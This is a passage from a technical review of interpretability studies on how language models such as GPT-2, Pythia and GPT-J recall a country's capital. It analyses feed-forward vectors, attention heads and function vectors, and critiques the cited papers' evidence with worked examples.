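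They repeated this for other countries and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, in which the right capital scores 1 for first place, 1/3 for third and 1/10 for tenth. The average rose from about 0.1 to about 0.33, the equivalent of moving from tenth place to third. The right capital came first in 21.3% of cases. The remaining cases averaged about 0.15, the equivalent of a position between sixth and seventh.

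The vector came from a question about a country, but it also worked for US states, raising the state capital's average rank from about 17th to fourth. On questions about a country's capital that came without a solved example, inserting the vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%. Part of this gain comes from making the model name the city immediately, because GPT-2 Medium normally begins its reply to such a question with "The", as in "The capital of Poland is Warsaw".

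The most common failure, seen for about 37% of countries, was that little changed. The top word usually remained the country, though occasionally it became the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 Medium has only weak associations between less common countries and their capitals. Names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces caused further errors.

The result also depends on replacing several layers. Inserting the vector at a single layer raised the right city's rank but did not make it the top prediction. The improvement was about the same at any one layer from 18 onwards, which suggests that several layers normally add similar vectors. In GPT-J, the same procedure had only a weak positive effect on capitals.

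### Why one vector cannot choose the capital

Suppose a feed-forward layer adds the same vector v to the last position whichever country the prompt names. Let h be the rest of the final vector and s the divisor from the normalisation step. Warsaw's lead over Beijing is then

logit(Warsaw) − logit(Beijing) = [h · (u(Warsaw) − u(Beijing)) + k] ÷ s

where k = v · (u(Warsaw) − u(Beijing)).

The number k does not depend on the prompt, so if it is positive, it helps Warsaw by the same amount whether the question is about Poland or China. Only h and s can differ between the two questions, and s cannot change which city leads because it is always positive.

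To answer both questions correctly, the model needs Warsaw to lead on the first and Beijing to lead on the second. Write m(Poland) for Warsaw's lead on the first question before the vector is added, and m(China) for Beijing's lead on the second, both before division by s. The two conditions are

m(Poland) + k > 0 and m(China) − k > 0

Adding them cancels k and gives m(Poland) + m(China) > 0. If h were the same for both countries, the two leads would be opposites and sum to zero, so no vector v could make both answers right. The information that separates Warsaw from Beijing must therefore come from h.

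The vector can still turn countries into capitals, as in this example with invented logits.

| Token | Question about Poland, before | Question about China, before | Vector adds | Question about Poland, after | Question about China, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 10 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| Warsaw | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Beijing | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Adding the vector changes the top word from the country to its capital on both questions, but the right capital leads the wrong one by 4 points both before and after. The logit lens would show a sudden switch to the right answer at a layer that doesn't increase Warsaw's lead over Beijing.

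The argument does not extend to rival answers from the same country. A constant vector could add more to Canberra's score than to Sydney's, and generally more to capitals' scores than to other cities'. If the model adds this vector only when the prompt asks for a capital, the vector could settle the choice between Canberra and Sydney without helping the model choose between Canberra and Rome. Merullo and colleagues did not compare capitals with other cities in the same country. *Summing Up the Facts* attributes a similar general preference for capitals in Pythia models to attention heads.

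### What supplied Beijing

Some of the necessary information was present in the nonsense prompt before the intervention. Although the text only repeated the country's name, the right capital already ranked about tenth on average out of some 50,000 tokens. A vector that represents "China" apparently gives "Beijing" a high score too, perhaps because the two words occur in similar contexts. The researchers did not publish the ranks of competing cities, so Shanghai may have ranked above Beijing before the intervention.

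The attention layers may have supplied more information about Beijing. Merullo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs from layer 18 up, but attention in those layers still worked as usual. Its heads could read the vector at "China" in the text and add information about the capital. The inserted vector could also change what the heads attend to. The derivation above covers only the inserted vector's direct contribution to the logits, not these indirect effects.

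The experiment shows that layer 19's output for Poland is useful for many other countries, but not that the layer produces the same output for every country. When the model answers a question about China, the feed-forward layer might add the general vector plus something specific to Beijing, which the output taken from Poland would lack. This could also explain some of the 37% of cases without an effect. Comparing the layer's actual outputs for Poland and China along the direction u(Warsaw) − u(Beijing) would test this directly, but the paper does not include that comparison.

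Experiments on larger models give mixed support to the idea of a constant vector. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates the computation from a subject's vector s to the model's output in two ways:

output ≈ s + b

output ≈ W s + b

The first adds a fixed vector b to s, an approach inspired by Merullo and colleagues. The second also multiplies s by a matrix W. Across many relations, the first performed poorly and the second was much more accurate. The difference matters for the choice of capital because how much W s contributes to Warsaw's lead over Beijing depends on the country. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia, 2025) found that the relative importance of the matrix and the fixed vector depends on the relation.

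Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found a constant vector that works better. They ran Llama-2-7B on short texts such as "She travelled to Athens" and saved the vector at the last token of the place name. They then calculated

Athens − Greece + China

and checked which word in the dataset had the nearest vector. With the model's original vectors, sums like this led to the right word 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when the researchers first multiplied each vector by a matrix built from the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words.

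This directly tests the right capital against others, since the candidates include every capital in the dataset. The difference between the vectors for Athens and Greece is the same whichever country's vector it is added to, so the vector for China must supply the information that picks out Beijing. The heads' weights seem to isolate a part of each vector in which the step from country to capital is more consistent across countries. However, Feucht and colleagues did the arithmetic outside the model and did not test whether Llama-2-7B answers questions this way. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of the same idea, in which a vector for the task of finding a capital combines with a vector for the country.

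### Seven heads that read the country

The same three researchers seem to have reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). This time they used path patching on prompts such as "The capital of France is". They formed 200 pairs from 47 countries whose name and capital are each a single token.

For each pair, the researchers replaced one component's output with its output for the other country and measured the change in the logit difference between the two capitals. Unlike the earlier experiment, this compares the right answer with a closely related wrong one. Most of the components with a strong effect on the output were attention heads. The paper lists seven, in layers 14 to 21, which attend from "is" to the country and promote its capital. Four of the seven also copy words from the prompt in other tasks,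 such as identifying the colour of an object.

The researchers then traced what these heads depend on. An attention head's value vectors determine what it copies, and other vectors determine which positions it copies from. Changing the value vectors at the country's position had the largest effect. These vectors depended mainly on feed-forward layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 at that position, especially layer 0.

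This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which feed-forward layers add facts to the subject's vector and attention heads extract the answer. But layer 0 may matter mainly because it helps to identify the country, rather than because it stores capitals, since its input contains little more than the token itself.

Path patching shows that these heads carry information that separates the two capitals, but it also leaves unclear whether that information is the country or the city. In the general procedure that the paper describes, later feed-forward layers recompute their outputs after each change. If a head delivered only "France" and a later feed-forward layer turned this into "Paris", the whole change would still count as an effect of the head.

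The constant vector would explain why the feed-forward layers at the last position looked less important here, because swapping countries doesn't reveal any contribution that is the same for both. The two experiments on GPT-2 Medium are therefore compatible, but the path patching is more directly relevant to how the model chooses Paris over Rome.

Four of the seven heads may also be the source of Beijing in the first experiment. They are in layers 19 to 21, where attention remained active while the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs. It is unknown whether these heads promote Beijing in a text about tables and mugs.

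### Whether the prompt explains the difference

The two experiments also used different prompts: one had a solved example and a question, and the other had an unfinished sentence. Merullo and colleagues suggest that heads might copy only a country's name when the model has been unable to add facts to the country's vector, so a later layer has to find the capital. A change of prompt could then make the model find the capital at the last position instead of at the country's position. Word order gives little reason to expect this here, because "capital of" comes before the country in both prompts.

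Logit lens results also suggest that the prompt explains only part of the difference. When GPT-2 Medium received the question about Poland without a solved example, "Poland" was still the top word from layer 18 to layer 22, although the model then predicted "The". Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested the same model on unfinished sentences such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The country's name again rose first, and the capital's average probability overtook it at layer 15. The prompt format may have moved the switch from layer 15 to layer 19, but the country's name rises before the capital's with both kinds of prompt. Running both experiments on the same prompts would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the methods, but no one has done this.

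### Two heads in GPT-2 Small

Lv and colleagues mostly studied GPT-2 Small. They combined 15 countries with 15 sentence beginnings to make 225 prompts. At the last position, the logit lens showed both countries and capitals from layer 9 on. Countries ranked higher at first, and capitals overtook them at layer 10, the second-to-last layer.

The researchers used path patching to find the attention heads responsible. They replaced each head's output with its average over all 225 prompts, which removes what is specific to France but keeps what the prompts have in common, including that they ask for a capital. They then measured the logit of the right answer relative to the average logit of the whole vocabulary. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) mattered most.

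Heads L9H8 and L10H0 both attend mainly to the country. The more a head attended to the country, the more strongly its output pointed towards the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Lv and colleagues conclude that the heads copy the country to the last position, where the feed-forward layers can use it. They did not compare Paris with another city in the path patching.

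L9H8 does more than copy the country. The researchers passed the vector at the country's position through the head's fixed matrix and read the result through the output map. Correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens, and some still appeared when they used the country's initial token vector, which no layer had processed. The head's weights thus contain part of the mapping from countries to capitals, much like the head in GPT-2 XL that maps "Korean" to "Seoul". The paper does not report for how many of the 15 countries this worked.

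The other head, L10H0, did not show this ability. It was also active in other tasks, including one about the developers of products such as the iPhone, where L9H8 played no part. Lv and colleagues think it strengthens whatever answer is already prominent.

L9H8 is the most interesting component in this model for the choice between capitals. It receives a different vector for each country, so it can raise Paris for France and Rome for Italy, which a constant vector can't do. Direct logit attribution to the difference between the Paris and Rome logits would measure how much its output favors one capital over the other, but the paper reports only the effect on the right answer.

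The two heads remained important when the researchers put the country first, as in "France's capital is". But the model's predictions about what kind of word should follow became less certain. At layer 9, the country's average probability dropped from about 50% to 5%, and the top word was usually "located".

### How much a coefficient of 0.08 supports

Lv and colleagues also propose that each feed-forward layer strengthens useful heads and weakens others. To test this, they approximated the layer's output at the last position as a weighted sum:

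feed-forward output ≈ b + w₀ · (head 0) + … + w₁₁ · (head 11) + w(stream) · (stream before the layer)

Here each head stands for the vector it outputs. Each weight is a single number, and the weights and the vector b are the same for all prompts. The feed-forward layer adds more of a head's output if the head's weight is positive and removes some of it if the weight is negative.

In layer 9, only three weights were positive: 0.08 for L9H8, 0.05 for the earlier stream and 0.04 for head 2. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layer makes the country stand out by amplifying L9H8. L9H8's weight is stable, ranging from 0.073 to 0.084 when they fitted the model to different parts of the data, but it is very small. After the feed-forward layer, the stream contains about 1.08 times L9H8's original output and 1.05 times the earlier stream, so the head has gained less than 3% relative to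 the earlier stream.

The negative weights are larger. The layer removes about a quarter of the output of heads 1 and 4, and 64% of the output of head 11. L9H8 might therefore stand out because the layer weakens other heads, if their outputs compete with the country's name. The paper does not test this by removing the amplification or the suppression separately.

Layer 10 fits the proposal less well. The weight for L10H0, the second most important head, was about −0.07 in every fit, so the feed-forward layer slightly weakens that head. The weight for another layer 10 head varied from −0.33 to −1.43 between fits.

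The accuracy of the approximation is also uncertain. Lv and colleagues report errors of 1.56% for layer 9 and 0.98% for layer 10, but their formula appears to divide the typical error in a single number of the vector by the length of the entire vector. GPT-2 Small's vectors contain 768 numbers, so the error in the whole vector would be about 28 (√768) times as large, or 43% of the output's length in layer 9 and 27% in layer 10.

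Replacing the real feed-forward outputs with the approximation in the model itself hardly changed the average logit of the right answer, which was 13.08 in one version and 13.15 in the other. This is reassuring about the right answer, but its logit alone does not show whether Paris kept its lead over Rome.

A more basic limitation is that the approximation cannot represent a feed-forward layer that looks up Paris for France and Rome for Italy. Everything in it that is specific to France is a scaled copy of what the heads or earlier layers have already provided, and the only new information, b, is the same for every country. A lookup would end up in the error, which at 27% leaves room for one. The regression therefore cannot establish that the heads, rather than the feed-forward layers, select the capital, because it assumes this from the start.

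### Layer 10 in GPT-2 Small

The table shows the average probabilities from the logit lens as the last position passes through layer 10. The last column is the combined probability of all other words.

| Vector at the last position | Country | Right capital | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 10 | 46% | 20% | 34% |
| After attention | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| After the feed-forward layer | 29% | 32% | 39% |

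The feed-forward layer puts the capital ahead of the country mostly by lowering the country's probability, which falls by 25 percentage points, while the capital's rises by only 4. Most of the lost probability goes to other words, whose share more than doubles.

After attention, the right capital had an average probability of 28%, while all words other than it and the country had a combined 18%. So on average, the right capital was already ahead of every rival capital before the feed-forward layer in layer 10 acted. This is the paper's best evidence about when GPT-2 Small separates Paris from Rome, although another city may have been ahead on some of the 225 prompts. L9H8 probably contributed to this lead, but the feed-forward layer in layer 9 and other components may have too.

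The feed-forward layer may have reduced the right capital's lead over some rival words. Before the layer, the right capital was about one and a half times as probable as all other words combined, excluding the country. Afterwards, it was slightly less probable than those words combined. They may be mostly continuations such as "not", which GPT-2 Small often predicts after "The capital of France is". But ruling out a gain for Rome would require separate figures for other capitals.

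When Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to the feed-forward output alone, both the country and the capital had a probability of 0%. An invented example shows why this result, taken alone, wrongly suggests that the layer has nothing to do with capitals.

| Token | Stream after attention | Feed-forward output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Paris | 11.4 | 0 | 11.4 |
| the | 2 | 8 | 10 |

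When the lens is applied to the feed-forward output alone, "the" gets a probability of over 99.9% and "Paris" almost none. But adding that output to the stream moves "Paris" from 0.6 points behind "France" to 0.4 points ahead. The lens shows which words a vector would predict without the rest of the stream, but the vector's effect on the comparison between two words depends on how much it changes each word's score.

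Lv and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the feed-forward output instead. The output vectors for a country and its capital, such as u(France) and u(Paris), define a plane. They kept only the part of the feed-forward output that lies in this plane and measured its angle to u(Paris) − u(France), the direction that favours the capital over the country. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles.

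The cosine with the direction from countries to capitals was 0.946 (about 19°) for b, the constant part from the regression, but only 0.361 (about 69°) for the whole feed-forward output. The whole output is less closely aligned because it also includes the terms that b leaves out. One of these is an earlier stream, in which the country is dominant, with a positive weight of about 0.1.

A cosine of 0.946 is less remarkable in a plane than in 768 dimensions, because a random direction in a plane would reach a cosine at least that high about one time in ten. Agreement across 15 countries makes chance a less likely explanation, but the countries are not independent tests, because the same vector b is used for all of them and the capitals' output vectors are probably similar. The projection discards the part of b outside the plane, so the cosine does not show how strong the effect is.

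Because b is constant, the derivation for GPT-2 Medium also applies to b. Adding b can help Paris overtake "France" and Rome overtake "Italy", but it changes Paris's score relative to Rome's by the same amount on both questions. The paper's summary, in which a deep feed-forward layer moves the model's prediction from "France" towards "Paris", is accurate only for the step from country to capital. The evidence from b does not show that the layer helps select Paris from among the capitals.

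The researchers found similar directions in GPT-2 Medium (cosine 0.661 at layer 15) and GPT-2 Large (0.821 at layer 27). In GPT-2 Large, the capital first overtook the country at layer 22, five layers before the best-aligned one. OPT-1.3B was different. On a prompt about England, the constant part of its layer 20 hardly pointed from "England" to "London" (cosine 0.1) and pointed mainly from "England" to "not". The paper says that London gained because England lost probability, but its table shows England rising from 67% to 74% and London falling slightly.

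### The last layer lowers the right answer

In GPT-2 Small, the correct capital loses most of its probability in the last layer. The loss is smaller if the prompt begins with solved examples.

| Solved examples | Before the last layer | After its attention | After its feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| One | 74.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Two | 77.6% | 61.0% | 44.3% |

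Merullo and colleagues described the final layers as a stage in which the answer no longer changes. They tracked the answer's rank, which can stay the same while its probability falls.

Lv and colleagues traced the loss to two causes. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some add common words such as "the" and "and". The feed-forward layer then moves the prediction further towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. When the researchers stopped the heads from attending to earlier tokens and subtracted the constant part of the feed-forward output, the capital's final probability rose from 5.5% to 25.9% on prompts without examples.

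They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, since training heavily penalizes a model for giving a wrong word a high probability. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits. Many sentences that begin "The capital of France is" don't continue with "Paris", so a model that predicts ordinary text should leave room for other words. Solved examples in the prompt make a city's name much more likely to come next, and the right answer is indeed lowered less with them. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the attention heads raise the right answer and only the feed-forward layer lowers it.

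The last layer can lower the probability of Paris while raising it relative to a rival answer. Without examples, the country's probability fell from 28.6% to 2.0%, proportionally more than the capital's, so the capital went from 1.15 times as probable as the country to 2.8 times. With one example, the ratio fell from about 44 to 30. Lv and colleagues do not report probabilities for other capitals, so the last layer's effect on Paris's lead over Rome is unknown.

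## Heads that favour every capital and heads that favour the right one, in Pythia

In GPT-2, a constant vector can turn a country into its capital without helping the model to choose between capitals. *Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, reports a similar division among individual attention heads in Pythia 2.8B. Some heads raise the scores of many cities whatever the country, while others raise the scores of words connected with the country whatever the question. Berlin scores highest for Germany because both kinds of head favour it, but only the second kind does much to separate it from Rome.

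### Two sets of rivals for Berlin

The prompts have the form "Fact: Germany has the capital city of". The country comes first, so its vector cannot depend on the relation.

The researchers compared the right answer with two sets of wrong ones. When the question is about Germany's capital, set S contains other facts about Germany, such as "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", and set R contains right answers for other countries, such as "London", "Rome" and "Canberra". The right answer, "Berlin", is both a fact about Germany and a capital. GPT-4 generated the lists, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

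With both sets, the comparison also covers components that favour cities in general, whose effects cancel out when Rome is the only competing answer. But the published examples for Germany don't include a harder competing answer, such as Munich.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so direct logit attribution can be split in the same way. If a(k) is the head's attention weight on position k, x(k) the normalised vector there and W the head's fixed matrix, then

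contribution of position k to Berlin's logit = a(k) · (W x(k)) · u(Berlin)

leaving aside the final normalisation. The researchers added up these contributions separately for the subject's tokens and for the relation's tokens, "has the capital city of". They then averaged each total over all prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by the ratio between the two:

- In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens.
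- In a relation head, the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's.
- All other heads are mixed heads.

The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a head that adds 1.1 points from "Germany" and 0.1 from the relation is a subject head, while one that adds 0.9 from "Germany" and 0.1 from the relation is a mixed head. Among the ten heads that contributed most to each prompt's answer, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

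The split shows where a head reads information, which may not be where the information originated. An earlier head can copy facts about Germany to the word "city", and a later head that reads those facts from "city" will look like a relation head.

### What the heads and feed-forward layers add

For "Fact: England has the capital city of", the strongest relation head mostly raises words such as "city", "metropolitan" and "urban". London is eighth on its list and Paris 25th, with Delhi, Dublin, Mumbai and Chicago further down. The head would probably also favour London on a question about Germany, because the researchers found that the cities relation heads favour hardly changed from country to country. Mumbai and Chicago are not national capitals, which suggests that the head raises cities in general and would do little to separate Berlin from Munich.

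Subject heads draw on the facts that earlier layers have added to the subject's vector. Passing this vector through a head's matrix and reading the result through the output map shows what the head can extract. With head 2 in layer 17 (L17H2), the Colosseum's vector produced "Italy" and "Rome", and the Eiffel Tower's vector produced "Paris" and "France" but also "London". Another subject head produced "Milan" as well as "Rome" for the Colosseum. These heads favour the right country, but their output can include close rivals.

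Subject heads often extract facts that the prompt does not ask for. For example, one still promotes "basketball" as an answer when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. But the relation in the prompt can affect how strongly a head attends to the subject. L17H2, for instance, attends more when the prompt asks for a country or city. The researchers found only a handful of such cases and considered them relatively unimportant, but all involved facts about countries, so they may matter more for capitals than for sports.

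Mixed heads read from both places. The table shows how much head 22 in layer 23 adds to two logits for a prompt about which country the Taj Mahal is in.

| Source of the contribution | India | Pakistan | India's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Taj Mahal" | 0.863 | 0.684 | 0.179 |
| "is in the country of" | 0.248 | 0.223 | 0.025 |
| Whole head | 1.106 | 0.907 | 0.199 |

The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third, presumably because the head also attends to "Fact:". The head adds 1.1 to India's logit, but this is only 0.2 more than it adds to Pakistan's, and nearly all of that difference comes from the subject's tokens. Another mixed head, in layer 26, raises "Paris" slightly more than "France" when the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, so other components have to reverse that difference for the model to answer correctly.

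The feed-forward layers at the last position behave more like relation heads. For England, their summed outputs directly raise "Budapest", "Oslo", "Birmingham" and "Belfast" most, and "London" is not in the top 50. Their preferences vary little between countries.

### How the sum picks Berlin

The researchers call recall additive when several components with different outputs each raise the right answer's score, and that answer has the highest total even if some components would not pick it alone. The numbers in this table are invented.

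| Toy component | Berlin | Rome | Munich | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation head | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Subject head | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed head, from "Germany" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed head, from "capital city of" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feed-forward layers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

Berlin has the highest total, although no component gives it alone the highest score. It leads Rome by 3 points. The subject head and the mixed head's contribution from "Germany" together add 4 points to this lead, and the feed-forward layers subtract 1. Berlin leads Munich by only 1 point, which comes entirely from the relation head. In this example, that head raises capitals slightly more than other cities. Pythia 2.8B needs some preference of this kind to rank Berlin above Munich, but the paper does not identify its source.

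In its purest form, the additive account gives each possible answer x the score

score(x) = A(x, subject) + B(x, relation)

This is enough to pick out the right capital, because if A is high for everything German and B is high for every capital, only Berlin is high for both.

Adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation would not be enough for every pair of relations. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in Rome, and another was born in Rome and died in Paris. If the contributions simply add, the score for Paris minus the score for Rome is a₁ or a₂ for the first or second person, plus b₁ for birthplace or b₂ for place of death. Answering "Paris" for the first person's birthplace and the second person's place of death requires a₁ + b₁ > 0 and a₂ + b₂ > 0. Answering "Rome" for the other two questions requires a₁ + b₂ < 0 and a₂ + b₁ < 0. These conditions cannot all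 hold, because the first two make the sum of all four numbers positive and the last two make it negative. A model that answers all four questions correctly must therefore let the relation change what it takes from the subject, for example by changing which heads attend to the subject.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows in theory how attention alone could produce the additive pattern. It constructs a one-layer network without feed-forward layers, in which one head reads the relation and outputs the sum of all answers of that type, and another head handles the subject.

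### What happens without each mechanism

The researchers also removed each component type's direct contribution to the logits and measured the model's loss on the right answer. They left indirect effects in place because other components can compensate when one fails completely. For capitals, the loss was 1.41 before any removal. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean, e^−loss).

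| Direct contribution removed | Increase in loss | Typical probability of the right capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24% |
| Subject heads | 67% | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 91% | 7% |
| Relation heads | 206% | 1.3% |
| Feed-forward layers | 223% | 1.1% |

Removing the relation heads or the feed-forward layers increased the loss most, although these components do little to favour Berlin over Rome. The loss depends on the right answer's probability among all words. Without the components that make cities more likely, Berlin may become less likely than "the" or "German" while remaining more likely than Rome. The losses therefore show that all four mechanisms help the model name the capital, but not how much each helps it choose between capitals.

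The ranking also depends on the relation. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, while removing the mixed heads raised it by 346%.

### A small dataset and direct effects

The evidence on capitals comes from ten countries. The researchers wrote the dataset by hand and describe it as 106 prompts for ten relations, although the subjects they list for each relation add up to 93. They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's top ten words. A prompt about Germany could therefore count as correct even if the model ranked Rome above Berlin, but the right answer usually came first.

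For England, London ranked first, and the highest-ranked capital in set R was Kuala Lumpur, at 36th. Competing answers ranked closer to the top when the answer was a country. For the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, Belgium ranked second and Paris third.

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects, so the researchers also swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different subjects to test whether these heads depend on the subject. For sports, this did not change the average logit difference between the two subjects' answers. For countries, the difference fell slightly, so the relation heads probably carried some information about the subject. The paper does not show this test for capitals.

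The dependence was clearer in Pythia 6.9B. Head 6 in layer 26 attended only to the relation's tokens, yet it raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. Information about the player had therefore reached the word "sport" before this head attended to it.

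They looked for the same effect in the mixed heads of Pythia 2.8B by blocking most of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. In what the heads read from the relation, the right answer fell by 167 places on average, but one case, in which the answer already ranked below 22,000th, accounts for 95% of that average. The answer's rank worsened in 11 of the 18 cases, with a median fall of 2 places, so the evidence is weaker than the average suggests.

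Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested where four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters get information about the relation. They trained classifiers to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the attention heads' outputs just before the answer. Accuracy was about 90% with the heads' full outputs, but only about 65% with the part that came from the subject's last token. Most of this information therefore comes from other tokens, as the additive account predicts. The 65% is still well above chance (20%), perhaps partly because different relations have different kinds of subject.

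### Finding capital heads from their weights

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used a head's weights, rather than a few prompts, to calculate which output tokens it would raise for each input token. For GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and the Pythia models they tested, they counted a head as a country-to-capital head if the right capital was among its top ten tokens for at least 15% of countries. For Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary, they used the top 25.

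In one experiment, removing the heads that scored highest on this measure (up to 150 of them) lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% without harming performance on other tasks. Removing random heads lowered accuracy on capitals only to 95%.

But a head can pass the 15% threshold without favouring the right capital for each country. A head that raised the scores of the same ten capitals for every country would be right for ten countries. If the test includes 47 countries, the number with single-token names and capitals in one of the GPT-2 experiments, that is 21%, so a relation head could pass. Comparing a head's scores for Berlin and Rome when the input is "Germany" and when it is "Italy" would separate relation heads from heads that favour the right capital.

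### Agreement and conflict with a late feed-forward layer

The Pythia results largely match those from GPT-2 Medium, where the vector from layer 19 also helped with many countries but could not distinguish between their capitals.

The two accounts would conflict if a late feed-forward layer looked up the specific capital, favouring Berlin for Germany and Rome for Italy. The researchers saw no such preference in Pythia, but they added up the outputs of all the feed-forward layers. If one layer raised Berlin's lead by a point and the others together lowered it by a point, the effects would cancel out in the total. The researchers also say their analysis covers only part of what these layers do, and they leave unexplained some indirect effects that depended on the subject, which they found for some relations.

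Pythia's architecture also differs from GPT-2 Medium's. In GPT-2 Medium, "Warsaw" overtook "Poland" when the feed-forward layer processed the attention output from the same layer. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time Course MechInterp* that Pythia computes attention and feed-forward outputs in parallel. A head's output in Pythia can therefore reach a feed-forward layer only from the next layer on.

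There is also evidence that some feed-forward layers do select the right answer. Niwa and colleagues tested four models on facts that change with the year. Direct logit attribution showed that upper feed-forward layers at the last position favoured the right year's answer over another year's, while lower and middle layers contributed almost nothing to this preference. The overall effect was still close to additive. In three models, the gain when only the subject could attend to the year plus the gain when only the last position could came within 5% of the gain when both could. In the fourth, the sum was 7% lower. Contributions can therefore add up even when feed-forward layers help to choose between rival answers.

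Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer can store a set of facts in either its attention matrices or its feed-forward layer. Either is sufficient if its number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts and some further size requirements are met. Different models may therefore divide the task differently between the two.

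### A vector for the task of naming a capital

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a vector that resembles the output of Pythia's relation heads but has a larger indirect effect. They gave GPT-J prompts with solved examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and averaged each attention head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and inserted these averages one head at a time. The ten heads that did most to restore the right answers across many tasks define the function vector:

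function vector = sum of the ten heads' average outputs for the task

For capitals, the average is over many countries, so the vector contains little that is specific to any one of them. When the researchers applied the output map to it, the top five words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid".

They then gave GPT-J a country without any solved examples and added the vector at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The model named the right capital in 83.2% of cases, counting only countries it had answered correctly with ten examples.

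A vector that is the same for every country cannot single out the right capital through its direct effect, so later layers must combine it with information about the country. The vector lost most of its effect when the researchers inserted it in late layers, where few layers remained to combine it with that information.

The list of capitals only partly explains why the original vector works. The researchers trained new vectors to match its word probabilities. A vector that matched them for the top 100 words reached 58.1% accuracy, and one that matched them for the whole vocabulary reached 29.0%, although both figures varied widely between runs.

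The function vector for capitals also worked in a harder task with rival countries in the prompt. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", GPT-J had to name the capital of the last country. The researchers built a vector for this from three others:

last capital = last word + first capital − first word

With this vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten solved examples instead.

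These results suggest a gap in the account of Pythia's relation heads. A head might directly raise the logits of many capitals and also cause later layers to look up the right one, but direct logit attribution would show only the first effect. Swapping the head's output between the Germany and Italy prompts would not reveal the second effect either, since both prompts ask for a capital. But the heads that Todd and colleagues studied mostly attend to the answers in solved examples, which the Pythia prompts did not have, so the two groups of heads may work differently.

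### When heads take on these roles in OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues studied how heads specialise during training by comparing 40 early snapshots of OLMo-7B with the final model, using 160 facts. Nineteen of the facts were about capitals, in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

For each token, they traced which components contributed to the model's prediction. They called a head general if it contributed to more than 10% of predictions across whole sentences. Some of the remaining heads contributed mainly to predicting answers for a particular relation, and others only for individual facts.

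| Role of the head | Early in training | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Answers for a relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answers for individual facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The last row also includes a few heads that mainly process subjects and answers. OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so most were still inactive by this measure at the end of training.

These roles are based on when a head takes part, not on what it adds to the logits. A head that read a country's name and raised its capital, such as "Ottawa" for "Canada", would count as a relation-answer head in OLMo-7B but a subject head in Pythia. The growth from 8 to 78 therefore does not show that OLMo-7B learned to raise every capital before it learned to choose the right one.

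Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified model with one attention head does learn in that order. During one stage of training, its answer depends only on the relation, so it would give the same range of capitals for every country. It takes the subject into account only later.

OLMo-7B's answers about official languages fit this pattern. After 20 billion training tokens, the right language was among the top ten words for all 14 countries in the test, but it came first for all of them only after 83 billion. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that ranked the same ten widely spoken languages highest for every country could include the right answer for most of them.

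Heads for individual facts changed roles most often. Between neighbouring snapshots, they had a 48% chance of keeping their role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive, while general heads had a 95% chance of remaining general. Only about a fifth of the heads that handled individual facts in either the last early snapshot or the final model did so in both. But more than two thirds of the training took place between the two, from 838 billion to 2.7 trillion tokens.

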